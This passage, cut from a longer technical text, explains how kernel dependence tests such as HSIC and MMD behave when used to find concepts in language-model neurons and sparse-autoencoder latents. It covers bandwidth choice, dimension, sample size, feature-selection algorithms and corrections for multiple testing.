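The same difficulty arises when comparing layers. Processing can't add information about a concept, but HSIC can still be higher in a later layer than in an earlier one, for instance because the later layer multiplies a small difference by ten. This increase may be of interest, since the rest of the network may pick up a larger difference more easily, but it isn't a gain in information. HSIC may also be higher only because the bandwidth suits the later layer better.

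## Simulations: how kernel, dimension and sample size decide what is detected

With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is positive for every dependence, so the permutation test will detect any dependence given enough data, which may mean a dozen inputs or a million. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real dependence at a given sample size. Researchers usually estimate power by repeatedly simulating data with a known dependence, running the test each time and counting the detections.

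Xu and colleagues also give an approximate formula, which agrees well with their simulations even at moderate sample sizes. If the variables are independent, chance scores are of the order of 1/*n*, so the test's threshold is *r*/*n* for some constant *r*. If they are dependent, the estimate falls around the true HSIC with a standard deviation of about τ/√*n*. Hence

power ≈ Φ((*n*·HSIC − *r*) / (τ√*n*)),

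where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The test has an even chance of success at *n* = *r*/HSIC. With far fewer inputs it will usually find nothing, so a non-significant result doesn't show that a layer lacks the concept. The kernel affects both HSIC and *r*, and the ratio between them determines how much data the test needs.

### Kernels that are too wide or too narrow

The four-sentence example, with activations −1, 0, 0 and 1 and the two outer sentences labelled emotional, had a squared MMD of 0.355 at bandwidth 1. At bandwidth 10, the similarities are 0.995 for activations one unit apart and 0.980 for activations two units apart, so

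MMD² = (1 + 0.98020)/2 + 1 − 2 × 0.99501 ≈ 0.00007.

Detection depends on how HSIC compares with chance scores, and raising the bandwidth from 1 to 10 lowers the real HSIC proportionally more than the chance scores. With 25 copies of each sentence, the real HSIC is 29 times the average score after shuffling at bandwidth 1. At bandwidth 10, it is about a third of the shuffled average, with a p-value of about 0.5. Three copies of each sentence (twelve data points in all) are enough for a p-value below 0.05 at bandwidth 1, but bandwidth 10 requires about 1,000 data points.

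The reason is that a wide Gaussian kernel is almost linear. For a distance *d* much smaller than σ,

exp(−*d*²/2σ²) ≈ 1 − *d*²/2σ² + *d*⁴/8σ⁴.

After centring, the *d*² term is the linear kernel divided by σ², so it responds only to differences in means. Differences in variance first appear in the *d*⁴ term, which is smaller by a further factor of σ². Shuffling the labels produces small accidental differences in means, and at bandwidth 10 these outweigh the real difference in variance. Two classes with constant activations one unit apart would have a squared MMD 2.2 times that of the emotional code at bandwidth 1, and 134 times at bandwidth 10.

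A bandwidth that is too small causes a different failure. Real activations almost never repeat exactly, so as σ shrinks, every input becomes similar only to itself and *K* approaches the identity matrix. The score tr(*KHLH*) then approaches tr(*HLH*), which is the same for every shuffle of the labels, and the test can't detect anything. (The four sentences hide this problem because two of them have identical activations.)

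Albert, Laurent and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive test of independence based on HSIC measures*, turn this trade-off into a theorem for continuous variables. They measure dependence by the squared difference between the joint density and the product of the two separate densities, added up over all values. If both variables together have *D* dimensions and the same bandwidth σ in each, the smallest dependence that the test reliably detects is at most of the order of

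σ^(2*t*) + 1/(*n*σ^(*D*/2)),

where *t* measures how smooth that difference is. The first term is the detail that a wide kernel blurs away, and the second is sampling noise, which grows as the kernel narrows. The two balance at σ = *n*^(−2/(4*t* + *D*)), so more data permit a narrower kernel.

This balance also implies that detecting smaller differences takes much more data in higher dimensions. With *t* = 2, one neuron and one continuous concept, detecting a difference half as large (before squaring) takes 5.7 times as much data. The factor rises to 27 with ten neurons and about 28,000 with fifty. Albert and colleagues prove that no test can improve on this rate in the worst case over all densities of that smoothness. A particular concept may be much easier to detect than the worst case, and the theorem doesn't directly cover yes-or-no labels because they have no density.

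### The median distance

Nobody knows the right smoothness in advance, so researchers usually use the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of data points. In the four-sentence example, the six distances are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, which gives the σ = 1 used above. The heuristic adapts σ to the scale of the activations, and because it doesn't use the labels, researchers can apply it to the same data as the test.

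Setting the bandwidth to the median distance can still work badly in a layer whose neurons have different scales. Suppose the layer contains the emotional neuron and a second, irrelevant neuron with a standard deviation of 10. The median distance is then about 9.5, almost entirely because of the second neuron, so the kernel is nearly as wide for the emotional neuron as in the calculation with bandwidth 10. Scaling every neuron to unit variance solves this problem, but it also amplifies low-variance neurons that contain only noise.

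In Xu and colleagues' example, two random numbers share only their fifteenth decimal digit, and no kernel bandwidth detects the dependence in practice. A kernel narrow enough to register the digit needs pairs of numbers that agree in the first fourteen decimals. With normally distributed numbers, the first such pair should appear only after about 20 million samples. If the researcher first extracts the digit from both numbers, which changes the representation but not the amount of shared information, a handful of samples makes the dependence obvious.

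### Dimension

A layer of a language model has thousands of neurons, most of which may be irrelevant to a given concept. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) explain why these tests lose power in high dimensions. The error in estimating MMD or HSIC doesn't depend on the dimension, but the true value shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added, so it becomes harder to tell from zero. Some statisticians had believed that the tests cope well with high dimensions, partly because the estimation error stays the same.

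They also criticise earlier simulations that seemed to show otherwise. In one, the means of two normal distributions differed by 1 in every coordinate, so each added dimension gave more evidence of a difference. Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the information constant as the dimension grows, by fixing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions, a measure of how easily samples distinguish them, or the mutual information in independence tests. With normal distributions that differed only in the mean of one coordinate, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. The median heuristic did best in that case, but much wider bandwidths did better with Laplace distributions and a Laplace kernel. The power of distance correlation also fell with dimension.

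For a Gaussian kernel and a mean difference of length Δ, they obtain

MMD² ≈ Δ² / (σ²(1 + 2*s*²/σ²)^(*d*/2 + 1)),

where *d* is the number of dimensions and *s* is the standard deviation of the noise in each. Every dimension multiplies the average similarity between two inputs by (1 + 2*s*²/σ²)^(−1/2). If σ equals *s*, this factor is 0.58, so a hundred dimensions reduce the similarity to about 10⁻²⁴. The median heuristic avoids the collapse by letting σ grow with √*d*. MMD² then falls only as 1/*d*.

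The decline is steeper for nonlinear codes. Reddi and colleagues also consider two distributions with the same mean but different variances in one coordinate, a version of the two-sided code. With the median bandwidth, MMD² then falls as 1/*d*², because σ is large compared with the relevant coordinate and a wide kernel is nearly linear.

We can calculate the consequences for sample size in a simple model. Suppose a layer has *d* neurons with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1, and half of the inputs have the concept. In the linear code, one neuron's mean is higher by 1 when the concept is present. In the two-sided code, its mean stays the same but its standard deviation rises from 1 to 2. The table gives the approximate number of inputs needed for a Gaussian kernel with σ = √(2*d*), roughly the median distance, to have a 50% chance of detecting the concept at the 5% level.

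| Neurons in the layer | Linear code | Two-sided code |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 290 | 88,000 |
| 4,096 | 600 | 720,000 |

The required number of inputs grows as √*d* for the linear code and as *d*^1.5 for the two-sided one. It grows faster for the two-sided code even though that code has the stronger signal, with a KL divergence of 0.81 against 0.5 for the linear code. A test of the right neuron alone would detect the two-sided code with only a few dozen inputs. Neurons in a real layer are correlated, so its effective dimension is lower than the number of neurons and the true requirements may be far smaller. Even so, the example weakens the main argument for HSIC, which is that a Gaussian kernel on a whole layer can in principle detect every kind of code. At realistic sample sizes, it may detect little more than a linear kernel would.

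Faster versions of the test need even more data. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014) analyse one such version in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*. It uses far fewer pairs of inputs, so its computing time grows only in proportion to *n*. For a mean difference with a constant signal-to-noise ratio, they find that the test's power approaches 1 if *n* grows faster than the dimension. For a layer with thousands of neurons, using this faster test could therefore greatly reduce power.

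### Learning the kernel

Xu and colleagues' main simulation also places one relation among irrelevant dimensions. One coordinate of *X* and one coordinate of *Y* come from an equal mixture of two normal distributions, with correlations of +0.5 and −0.5, and every other coordinate is independent noise. The two correlations cancel, so no linear method can detect the relation. But the squares of the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.25, so a researcher who knew which coordinates to square would have a 50% chance of detecting the relation with about 60 samples.

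A Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth detected the relation reliably at 4 dimensions, given a reasonably large sample, but detected it poorly at 10 and 15. (These figures appear to be the dimensions of each variable, which would make the totals 8, 20 and 30.) The test that Xu and colleagues propose did much better. It passes each variable through a small neural network and applies a Gaussian kernel to the output. For variables with ten dimensions each, the network had hidden layers of 20 and 30 units and produced 20 features. The test also adds a small share of an ordinary Gaussian kernel on the raw data, which guarantees that the combined kernel is characteristic. Training determines the size of this share and the bandwidths.

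Their training procedure maximises the ratio HSIC/τ, which dominates the power formula when *n* is large. Maximising HSIC alone gave clearly lower power on every problem they tried, because a kernel can raise HSIC and its sampling noise together. The procedure omits the formula's threshold term, which is hard to estimate and reduced power on the harder problems when included.

With 200 or more test samples, the learned kernel had nearly perfect power at every total dimension up to 50. With 100 samples, its power fell slightly as the dimension grew. Each figure comes from five training runs with 100 test sets each, and each test used 500 shuffles. The false alarm rate was close to the intended 5%, ranging from 4.3% to 6.2% across the mixture problems. However, these sample sizes exclude the data used to train the kernel, which was 10,000 samples for total dimensions up to 30 and 100,000 above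 that, plus another 2,000 for deciding when to stop training.

The training data have to be separate from the test data. A kernel trained on a set of activation-label pairs will adapt partly to accidental patterns in the pairing. Shuffling destroys these patterns, so the real pairing would score higher than the shuffled ones even without any dependence. Choosing the best of twenty bandwidths has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the twenty tests were independent, at least one would give a false alarm at the 5% level 64% of the time. The true rate would be lower because scores at neighbouring bandwidths are strongly correlated. Repeating the whole selection for every shuffle would also be valid, but with a neural network it would take hundreds of training runs.

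Splitting the data reduces power, and Xu and colleagues measured this loss by giving every method the same total sample size. On the mixture problem, the learned tests used 70% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 10% for the test itself, while the median-bandwidth test used all of it. The methods that don't split the data beat some of those that do when the total sample was small, but the order reversed as it grew large. A researcher with a few hundred labelled inputs may therefore do better with a simple kernel.

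Another simulation by Xu and colleagues resembles the search for a concept in a network. They simulated a rat moving around a box and tested whether the firing rates of eight cells depend on the direction of its head. The cells respond to the rat's position, which is only subtly connected to its head direction. The learned kernel performed well. A Gaussian kernel with an optimised bandwidth performed poorly, although it had done reasonably well on a simpler problem with two scalar variables. They conclude that no Gaussian kernel on the raw firing rates suits this problem.

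HSIC with a fixed kernel requires no training, which is one of its advantages over a nonlinear probe, and learning the kernel removes that advantage. The p-value is still valid, but as with a nonlinear probe, the detected relation may depend on a combination of neurons that the tested model never computes.

### Testing several bandwidths at once

Albert and colleagues compute HSIC at a series of bandwidths, each half the previous one, so they need neither split the data nor commit to one bandwidth. Their test declares a dependence if at least one score exceeds its own threshold. To keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%, each single test uses a stricter level. The *m*-th bandwidth's share of the total level is 6/(π²*m*²), or 61% for the first, 15% for the second and so on. The test sets the thresholds from one set of shuffles and uses a second set to find how far it can relax all the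 levels together before the combined rate exceeds 5%. Because scores at neighbouring bandwidths are correlated, this is less strict than dividing 5% among the tests.

In theory, trying many bandwidths weakens the guarantee very little. It is the same as for the best single bandwidth, except that *n* becomes *n*/log log *n*. For the 6,920 training reviews in the sentiment example, log log *n* is 2.2, so the effect is comparable to losing about half of the data, up to constants that the theory leaves open. At this sample size, Albert and colleagues' rule gives nine bandwidths, from 1/2 down to 1/512, for one neuron and one continuous concept, but none for fifty neurons, because the theory requires far more data in that many dimensions. Researchers can still choose the bandwidths themselves. Xu and colleagues included an aggregated test in their comparison, also citing later work by Schrab and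 colleagues, and gave all its bandwidths equal weight.

Aggregating over many bandwidths protects against choosing a poor one, but it won't help if no Gaussian kernel suits the data, as with the simulated rat.

For single neurons, a test can also be trained without setting aside any real data. *Deep-testing* (Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou, 2026) trains a neural network on simulated datasets to distinguish dependent from independent variables, so all the real data remain available for the test. The network receives a picture of the scatter plot, the values of nineteen existing dependence measures, or both. In the paper's simulations, this approach had higher overall power than tests based on any one of the nineteen measures. So far it covers only pairs of single continuous variables, so it could relate one neuron, but not a whole layer, to a concept such as birth year. Its power to detect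 a new kind of dependence also depends on how well the simulated examples represent that kind.

### Reducing the dimension first

In the simple model above, reducing the layer from 4,096 to 100 dimensions would cut the number of inputs needed to detect the two-sided code from 720,000 to 2,900, provided the relevant neuron is kept. Principal component analysis is the obvious way to reduce the dimension, since it keeps the directions with the largest variance. It doesn't use the labels, so the researcher can apply it to all the data and then run an ordinary permutation test on the result.

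Principal component analysis keeps the relevant direction only if its variance is high enough, which depends on the code. A two-sided code adds variance. Across all inputs, the relevant neuron in the model has a variance of 2.5, while the others have 1. It is therefore the first principal component, and about 10,000 inputs are enough to estimate its direction fairly well. In a real layer, however, the directions with the largest variance may be unrelated to the concept, and principal component analysis would discard a code in a low-variance direction.

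Testing neurons or sparse-autoencoder latents one at a time reduces the dimension to one, where kernel tests work well. However, single-unit tests miss XOR codes, and running thousands of tests requires a much stricter significance threshold. A researcher could also reduce the dimension with a trained projection, but would then need to split the data again.

### Bias when neurons outnumber inputs

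When a layer has many more neurons than the dataset has inputs, the standard estimate of normalised HSIC can be high even when there is no dependence. In very high dimensions, all pairs of inputs are about equally far apart, so the off-diagonal entries of *K* are nearly equal. After centring, *K* is therefore nearly proportional to the centring matrix *H*, whatever the data.

For a yes-or-no concept, substituting *H* into the formula gives a normalised HSIC of 1/√(*n* − 1) for every possible labelling. With 100 inputs this is 0.10, which corresponds to a distance correlation of 0.32. The effect is worse when both variables have many dimensions, as when a researcher compares two layers. Both centred matrices are then proportional to *H*, so the normalised score approaches 1. Reddi and colleagues describe this result for distance correlation and credit it to Székely and Rizzo.

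The unbiased estimate that Song and colleagues introduced removes the diagonals and with them most of this spurious score. It is the better choice for comparing scores between layers of different widths or datasets of different sizes. It adds little power, though. Reddi and colleagues saw no perceptible difference in power between biased and unbiased MMD, and the unbiased distance correlation did no better than the biased one. With a Gaussian kernel, the reason is that the diagonal entries are all 1, so they add the same constant, tr(*HLH*), to the real score and to every shuffled score. The permutation test already accounts for that part of the bias.

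### Tokens from the same document

All of these sample sizes refer to independent inputs, so they don't apply to tokens from the same document. If *m* tokens from a review have activations with pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(*s*²/*m*)(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *s*² is the variance of a single activation. With 100 tokens per review and ρ = 0.1, this is 10.9 times what it would be for independent tokens. A dataset of 10,000 tokens from 100 reviews then contains about as much information on a neuron's class means as 920 independent tokens would.

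If sentiment had no relation to the neuron in this example, a two-sided test at the 5% level that shuffles labels token by token would still detect one about 55% of the time. Adding more tokens from the same reviews would raise this rate.

Shuffling the labels of whole reviews avoids these false alarms. For concepts that change from token to token, such as part of speech, the researcher can swap whole label sequences between documents of the same length. This keeps the order of labels within each sequence and breaks only the link between the labels and the activations.

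With this procedure, the number of documents limits the strength of the evidence. If five of ten reviews are positive, the labels can be arranged in 252 ways. Reversing all the labels leaves HSIC unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, however many tokens the reviews contain. Data splitting needs the same caution, because if tokens from one review end up in both the training and test sets, a learned kernel or a probe can score higher by recognising the review.

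### A linear probe on the same data

When the code is linear, a regularised linear probe is a strong competitor. With a very large penalty, a least-squares probe's weights become proportional to the covariances between the activations and the label. For a yes-or-no concept, the weight vector then points along the difference between the class means. In the model with equal noise in every neuron, no other direction would be better on average.

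Suppose a researcher trains such a probe on half of the inputs and tests on the other half whether its accuracy is above chance. For the linear code in a layer of 4,096 neurons, this procedure needs about 1,100 inputs to have an even chance of detecting the code, while the kernel test needs 600. Both numbers grow as √*d*. Much of the kernel test's advantage comes from using all the inputs at once, whereas the probe has to hold some back for testing.

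Detecting a relation takes less data than predicting well. If trained on 6,920 inputs from the same model, the probe would predict about 61% of new inputs correctly, compared with a best possible accuracy of 69%. Its accuracy would keep improving with more data long after both methods had detected the relation.

Both methods have enough data to detect a concept as clearly represented as sentiment is in the middle layers of the Llama models. An accuracy of 95% corresponds in this model to class means 3.3 standard deviations apart, and the kernel test would usually detect that difference with fewer than a hundred inputs.

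The order reverses if the linear code is in a quiet neuron. Suppose the neuron's shift and noise are both ten times smaller. The best possible accuracy is still 69%, but the neuron's contribution to squared distances falls by a factor of 100, so the kernel test needs about 60,000 inputs instead of 600. A probe with a moderate penalty can recover much of the loss by giving quiet directions larger weights. Standardising the neurons helps both methods, but if the quiet direction is a combination of many neurons, the researcher must also rescale the principal directions for the kernel test, which is harder to do reliably when data are scarce.

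## Choosing among many features: algorithms and counterexamples

A significant HSIC test on a layer of 4,096 neurons shows that the layer's activations depend on the concept, but not which neurons are responsible. To find them, a researcher has to score smaller parts of the layer and compare the results. There are too many possible sets of neurons to try them all, so every practical method simplifies the search in a way that misses relevant neurons in some cases.

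### Scoring units one at a time

The simplest search scores each neuron or sparse-autoencoder latent separately and sorts them by score. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) did this with mutual information for TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. The data were emergency-department visits, and the concepts were 660 diagnostic codes, ranging from broad groups to single diseases. With 192 neurons in each of 24 layers, there were about three million neuron-concept pairs.

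A neuron that responds to almost every diagnosis will score highly for many of them. The researchers therefore also computed selectivity, which is a neuron's mutual information with one concept divided by its total across all the concepts. Fewer than 1% of neurons were both significantly informative about a concept and significantly selective for it. Selectivity depends on which concepts are included, and a longer list tends to lower it.

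The results also depend on the significance test. In an earlier version of this work, Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, ranked 2,304 neurons against one another for each concept and used the rank as a p-value. The smallest possible value was 1/2,304, which exceeds 1 after correction for all the pairs, so only selectivity could ever be significant. The formula for selectivity treated scores for different codes as independent, although the codes are nested. The leading pairs involved transport accidents and congenital malformations. Neither is among the leading concepts in *ConceptTracer*, which used shuffled labels instead and dropped codes with fewer than 100 cases. (The version of TabPFN also changed, so the test may not be the only reason.)

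Testing units one at a time misses the exclusive-or code completely. The problem is milder when a concept corresponds to two latents firing together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examines 120 such overlaps. In some cases, a language model found nothing in common between the two latents, yet the tokens on which both fired formed a clear concept. Each latent would be related to that concept, but less strongly than the pair.

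Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. If fifteen latents all respond to favourable adjectives, they may fill the top fifteen places in a ranking for sentiment. A latent for negation would then rank below them, even though it would add more information to the first latent than another near-duplicate would.

### Backward elimination

Song and colleagues score each neuron in the context of the others. Their algorithm starts with the full set, leaves out each neuron in turn and computes HSIC for the rest. It then discards the 10% of neurons whose removal leaves HSIC highest, and repeats. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, this takes about 41,000 HSIC calculations. Each takes fairly little compute because squared distances are sums over neurons, so the program can subtract one neuron's contribution instead of recomputing the distances.

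This procedure can find an exclusive-or code. Removing either neuron of the pair reduces the true HSIC to zero, whereas removing an irrelevant neuron raises it, because that neuron only made similar inputs look less alike. Song and colleagues tested the procedure on data with two relevant dimensions and twenty of noise. Backward elimination picked out the relevant pair even in small samples. Forward selection failed because it starts from the best single features. Correlation and mutual information, computed one feature at a time, also failed.

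The advantage of backward elimination was less consistent on real data. Each method selected five features, and the same Gaussian-kernel classifier was trained on each set. On a forest-cover dataset, the error was 26% with backward elimination and 40% with a simple ranking by correlation. On a census dataset, it was 25% with backward elimination and 18% with the correlation ranking.

Twenty noise dimensions are also very few compared with the width of a language model layer. In a wide layer, the relevant pair hardly affects the full HSIC, so the first rounds may discard neurons almost at random. Ten random rounds would reduce 4,096 neurons to about 1,400 and keep both members of the pair only 12% of the time. Once one member is discarded, later rounds cannot restore it, and the other is useless on its own.

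### The highest-scoring set can omit a useful neuron

Backward elimination relies on the idea that a better set of neurons has a higher HSIC. Liu and Ruan (2024) proved in *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection* that this can be false even with unlimited data.

Their counterexample needs only two neurons. Code a balanced label as +1 or −1, and suppose that each neuron also outputs +1 or −1. The strong neuron matches the label with probability (1 + Δ₁)/2 and the weak one with probability (1 + Δ₂)/2, and their errors are independent once the label is fixed. For a Gaussian kernel, the formula that Liu and Ruan derive reduces to

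strong neuron alone: MMD² = 2Δ₁²(1 − *q*)
both neurons: MMD² = (Δ₁² + Δ₂²)(1 − *q*²),

where *q* = exp(−2/σ²) is the similarity of two inputs that differ in one neuron. Take Δ₁ = 0.8 and Δ₂ = 0.6, so that the neurons match the label 90% and 80% of the time. With σ = 1, *q* is 0.135. The table gives HSIC on the same scale as before (0/1 labels with the product kernel), and adds a fourth case in which the layer contains an exact copy of the strong neuron.

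| Neurons in the set | MMD² | HSIC | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1.107 | 0.069 | 0.53 bits |
| Weak | 0.623 | 0.039 | 0.28 bits |
| Strong and weak | 0.982 | 0.061 | 0.64 bits |
| Strong and its copy | 1.257 | 0.079 | 0.53 bits |

Without the copy, the strong neuron alone has the highest HSIC, so maximising HSIC discards the weak one. Yet the weak neuron is informative. When the two agree, they match the label 97% of the time, and when they disagree, the strong neuron is right only 69% of the time. (The gain is in the probabilities. The single best guess follows the strong neuron either way.)

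The score falls because the weak neuron makes some inputs with the same label less similar. Adding the weak neuron lowers average similarity within a class from 0.84 to 0.61, but lowers average similarity between classes only from 0.29 to 0.12. Adding a copy of the strong neuron instead contributes no new information, but it moves the two groups further apart and raises HSIC. The highest-scoring pair would therefore be the strong neuron and its copy.

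Liu and Ruan prove that such distributions exist for the Gaussian kernel, the Laplace kernel and a large family of similar ones. Giving each neuron a continuous weight, instead of either keeping or dropping it, doesn't solve the problem. With characteristic kernels, they can guarantee only that if the full set of neurons has some relation to the label, the selected set does too.

In the two-neuron example, HSIC keeps the weak neuron if Δ₂²/Δ₁² is greater than tanh(1/σ²). Maximising HSIC therefore selects both neurons if they are about equally informative or the kernel is wide enough. Any bandwidth above 1.25 would keep the neuron that is right 80% of the time, but even a bandwidth of 2 would drop one that is right 65% of the time. Letting σ grow with the square root of the number of neurons is a natural way to keep the kernel in proportion to typical distances, but it worsens the problem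 because HSIC then selects the strong neuron alone whenever Δ₁ exceeds Δ₂. A linear kernel avoids the problem, since its HSIC is a sum over neurons and can't fall when neurons are added, but it misses nonlinear codes.

A more general solution is to stop maximising dependence and instead look for a set of neurons whose activations, once known, leave no dependence between the label and the other neurons. Liu and Ruan note that this guarantees a set with all the information the neurons carry about the label, without assuming a particular form for the data. It requires inverting kernel matrices, so it takes more computation than HSIC.

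### HSIC Lasso

Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2012), in *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso*, turned the search into a regression. Let *K̄*ₖ be the centred similarity matrix for neuron *k* alone and *L̄* the centred similarity matrix for the labels. Their method, HSIC Lasso, approximates *L̄* by a weighted sum of the neurons' matrices, choosing the weights αₖ to minimise

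½‖*L̄* − Σₖ αₖ*K̄*ₖ‖² + λ Σₖ αₖ, with every αₖ ≥ 0.

The penalty λ sets many weights to exactly zero, and the neurons with positive weights form the selection. Multiplying out the square gives, apart from a constant,

−Σₖ αₖ HSIC(*k*, *Y*) + ½ Σₖ Σₗ αₖαₗ HSIC(*k*, *l*) + λ Σₖ αₖ.

The first term rewards weight on neurons that depend on the label. The second penalises weight on pairs of neurons that depend on each other, so near-duplicates do not all rank highly. As with a linear probe, the fitting problem is convex.

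Liu and Ruan say that their counterexample doesn't extend to HSIC Lasso. In the two-neuron example with a very small λ, HSIC Lasso gives both neurons positive weights, and the strong neuron's weight is 2.6 times the weak one's. If the layer also contains an exact copy of the strong neuron, the two copies share a fixed total weight, and any split between them is equally good. A selected latent may therefore stand for a group of interchangeable ones, and a latent that isn't selected may still be related to the concept.

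However, HSIC Lasso can't find an exclusive-or code. Each matrix *K̄*ₖ describes a single neuron, so both relevant neurons have an HSIC of zero with the label and get no weight. Adding a matrix for every pair would fix this, but 10,000 latents form 50 million pairs. Memory is a problem even without the pairs, because the matrices for 10,000 latents and 1,000 inputs contain ten billion numbers. Yamada and colleagues avoid storing them by looking up kernel values in a table of 4,096 entries, which reduces the memory needed to roughly ten million numbers.

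### The Sobolev Independence Criterion

A method that assigns a score to each neuron can still take combinations into account if it learns one function of all the neurons. Mroueh, Sercu and colleagues (2019), in *Sobolev Independence Criterion*, look for a function *f*(*a*, *y*) that is high for real pairs of activations and labels and low for shuffled ones. They maximise

E_real[*f*] − E_shuffled[*f*] − (λ/2)(Σⱼ *g*ⱼ)² − (ρ/2) E_shuffled[*f*²],

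where *g*ⱼ is the root-mean-square slope of *f* with respect to neuron *j*. The penalty on the slopes pushes *f* to ignore most neurons, much as a lasso penalty pushes weights to zero. Each neuron's importance is its share of the total slope, *g*ⱼ/Σₖ *g*ₖ.

If *f* is a neural network, it can represent an exclusive-or, and both neurons of the pair then have nonzero slopes. But the researcher has to train the network, and the scores vary with the random seed and the settings, so Mroueh and colleagues suggest averaging over several runs. With a fixed set of kernel features, the problem is convex, but the researcher again has to choose a kernel.

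They also compared the Sobolev criterion with the elastic net, a linear regression with a mixed penalty, for selecting among 7,251 features of cancer cell lines to predict the response to a drug. A neural network using the ten highest-ranked features had a squared error of 0.71 with the Sobolev criterion and 0.66 with the elastic net. For a random forest, the errors were 0.82 and 0.83. Results varied by 0.16 to 0.19 between runs, so the nonlinear method had no clear advantage here.

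### Ten thousand tests

The Sobolev criterion's importance scores add up to 1 even if no neuron is related to the concept. The highest score in a list also tends to be high partly by chance. To tell real relations from chance ones, the researcher needs a test that accounts for the size of the search.

Testing 10,000 unrelated latents, each at the 5% level, would produce about 500 false discoveries. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each latent needs a p-value of at most 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005. With *B* shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1), so a permutation test needs at least 199,999 shuffles per latent. With only twenty reviews, half of them positive, no number of shuffles is enough, because the p-value cannot fall below about 0.00001.

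A shared maximum statistic takes much less computation. The researcher shuffles the labels once, rescores all 10,000 latents against them and records only the highest score. After 999 such shuffles, each latent's corrected p-value is (*b* + 1)/1,000, where *b* is the number of shuffles whose highest score equals or exceeds that latent's real score. Like Bonferroni, this limits the probability of any false discovery, but it is usually more sensitive because twenty near-identical latents count as little more than one test. The scores must be on a common scale, or a few latents that tend to score high by chance will set the threshold for all the others.

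Knauer and colleagues used this correction and applied each shuffle to all 660 codes at once to preserve the relations between them. A Bonferroni correction for three million pairs would have required about 61 million shuffles. Some patients came to the emergency department several times, which can cause the same false alarms as several tokens from one review.

A researcher who can tolerate some errors can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of discoveries that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the target rate. The latents with the *k* smallest p-values are the discoveries. If 200 of 10,000 latents are clearly related to the concept and *q* is 0.1, the threshold is at least 0.002, and reaching a p-value that small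 takes only 499 shuffles, compared with 99,999 if only one latent is related. The procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below *q* when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. To cover every kind of dependence, the researcher must divide *q* by about 9.8 for 10,000 tests.

Held-out confirmation splits the inputs in two. The researcher searches for features on one half with any method, including backward elimination or a trained network, and tests only a shortlist on the other half. With a shortlist of 20, a Bonferroni correction requires 399 shuffles.

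| Procedure for 10,000 latents | Shuffles | Scores to compute | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 199,999 | 2 billion | Chance of any false discovery |
| Shared maximum | 999 | 10 million | Chance of any false discovery |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 200 clear discoveries | 499 | 5 million | Expected share of false discoveries |
| Held-out shortlist of 20 | 399 | 8,000, plus the search | Chance of any false discovery |

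Splitting the data reduces statistical power, but it also shows how much of a finding arose by chance in the search. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports an example from a related task, finding a rule that describes when a given latent fires. The search produced a rule for 79% of randomly chosen latents, but only 26% passed the held-out test.

### Knockoffs

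Researchers can also control false discoveries by generating a knockoff for each latent, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but no relation to the label beyond what the real latents provide. An irrelevant latent is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of latents that score below their knockoffs by at least a given margin therefore estimates how many irrelevant latents score above theirs by at least that margin.

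*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents, fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to them and their knockoffs together, and scored each latent by subtracting its knockoff's absolute weight from its own. At a target rate of 0.1, the procedure selected 129 latents. The selection rule implies that at most eleven latents had knockoffs whose absolute weights exceeded theirs by the margin required for selection or more.

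Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry real signal and the rest are noise or spurious correlations. But failure to select a latent doesn't show that it is irrelevant, because the score comes from a linear model and would miss a two-sided code. The guarantee for the selected latents also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the real latents. He generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, whereas many latents are zero for most inputs.

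The test is also narrower than HSIC because it counts a latent as relevant only if the latent is related to the label once all the other latents are known. Two exact copies of a sentiment latent would both count as irrelevant, because each is redundant given the other. This avoids listing duplicates, but it can miss a concept that several latents represent equally well.

*Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) shows that a lasso penalty alone does not reliably control false discoveries. In experiments on synthetic data with known answers, selection with knockoffs kept the false discovery rate below the target of 0.1, but with the lasso penalty alone the rate exceeded 0.1 in most cases. HSIC Lasso uses the same kind of penalty and also gives no guarantee about false discoveries.

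Results on real data are less reassuring. Mroueh and colleagues combined knockoffs with the Sobolev criterion to find HIV mutations that cause drug resistance. For all three drugs in one class, about half of the discoveries were false (47 to 61%). A linear model with the same knockoffs had a similar share of false discoveries (50 to 58%), which suggests that the errors came from the knockoffs or the list of true mutations, not the importance score. For one drug in another class, the linear model found no mutations, while the Sobolev criterion found seven, all true.

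### Rankings from linear methods

Researchers more often rank neurons with linear methods. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues compared six ranking methods on BERT and two related language models in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023). The simplest takes the difference between a neuron's average activation with and without the concept. Three others use the absolute weights of a linear probe with a lasso, ridge or elastic-net penalty. The fifth measures how much a neuron's high activations overlap with the concept. The sixth fits normal distributions to the activations and selects neurons one at a time, adding the most useful one at each step.

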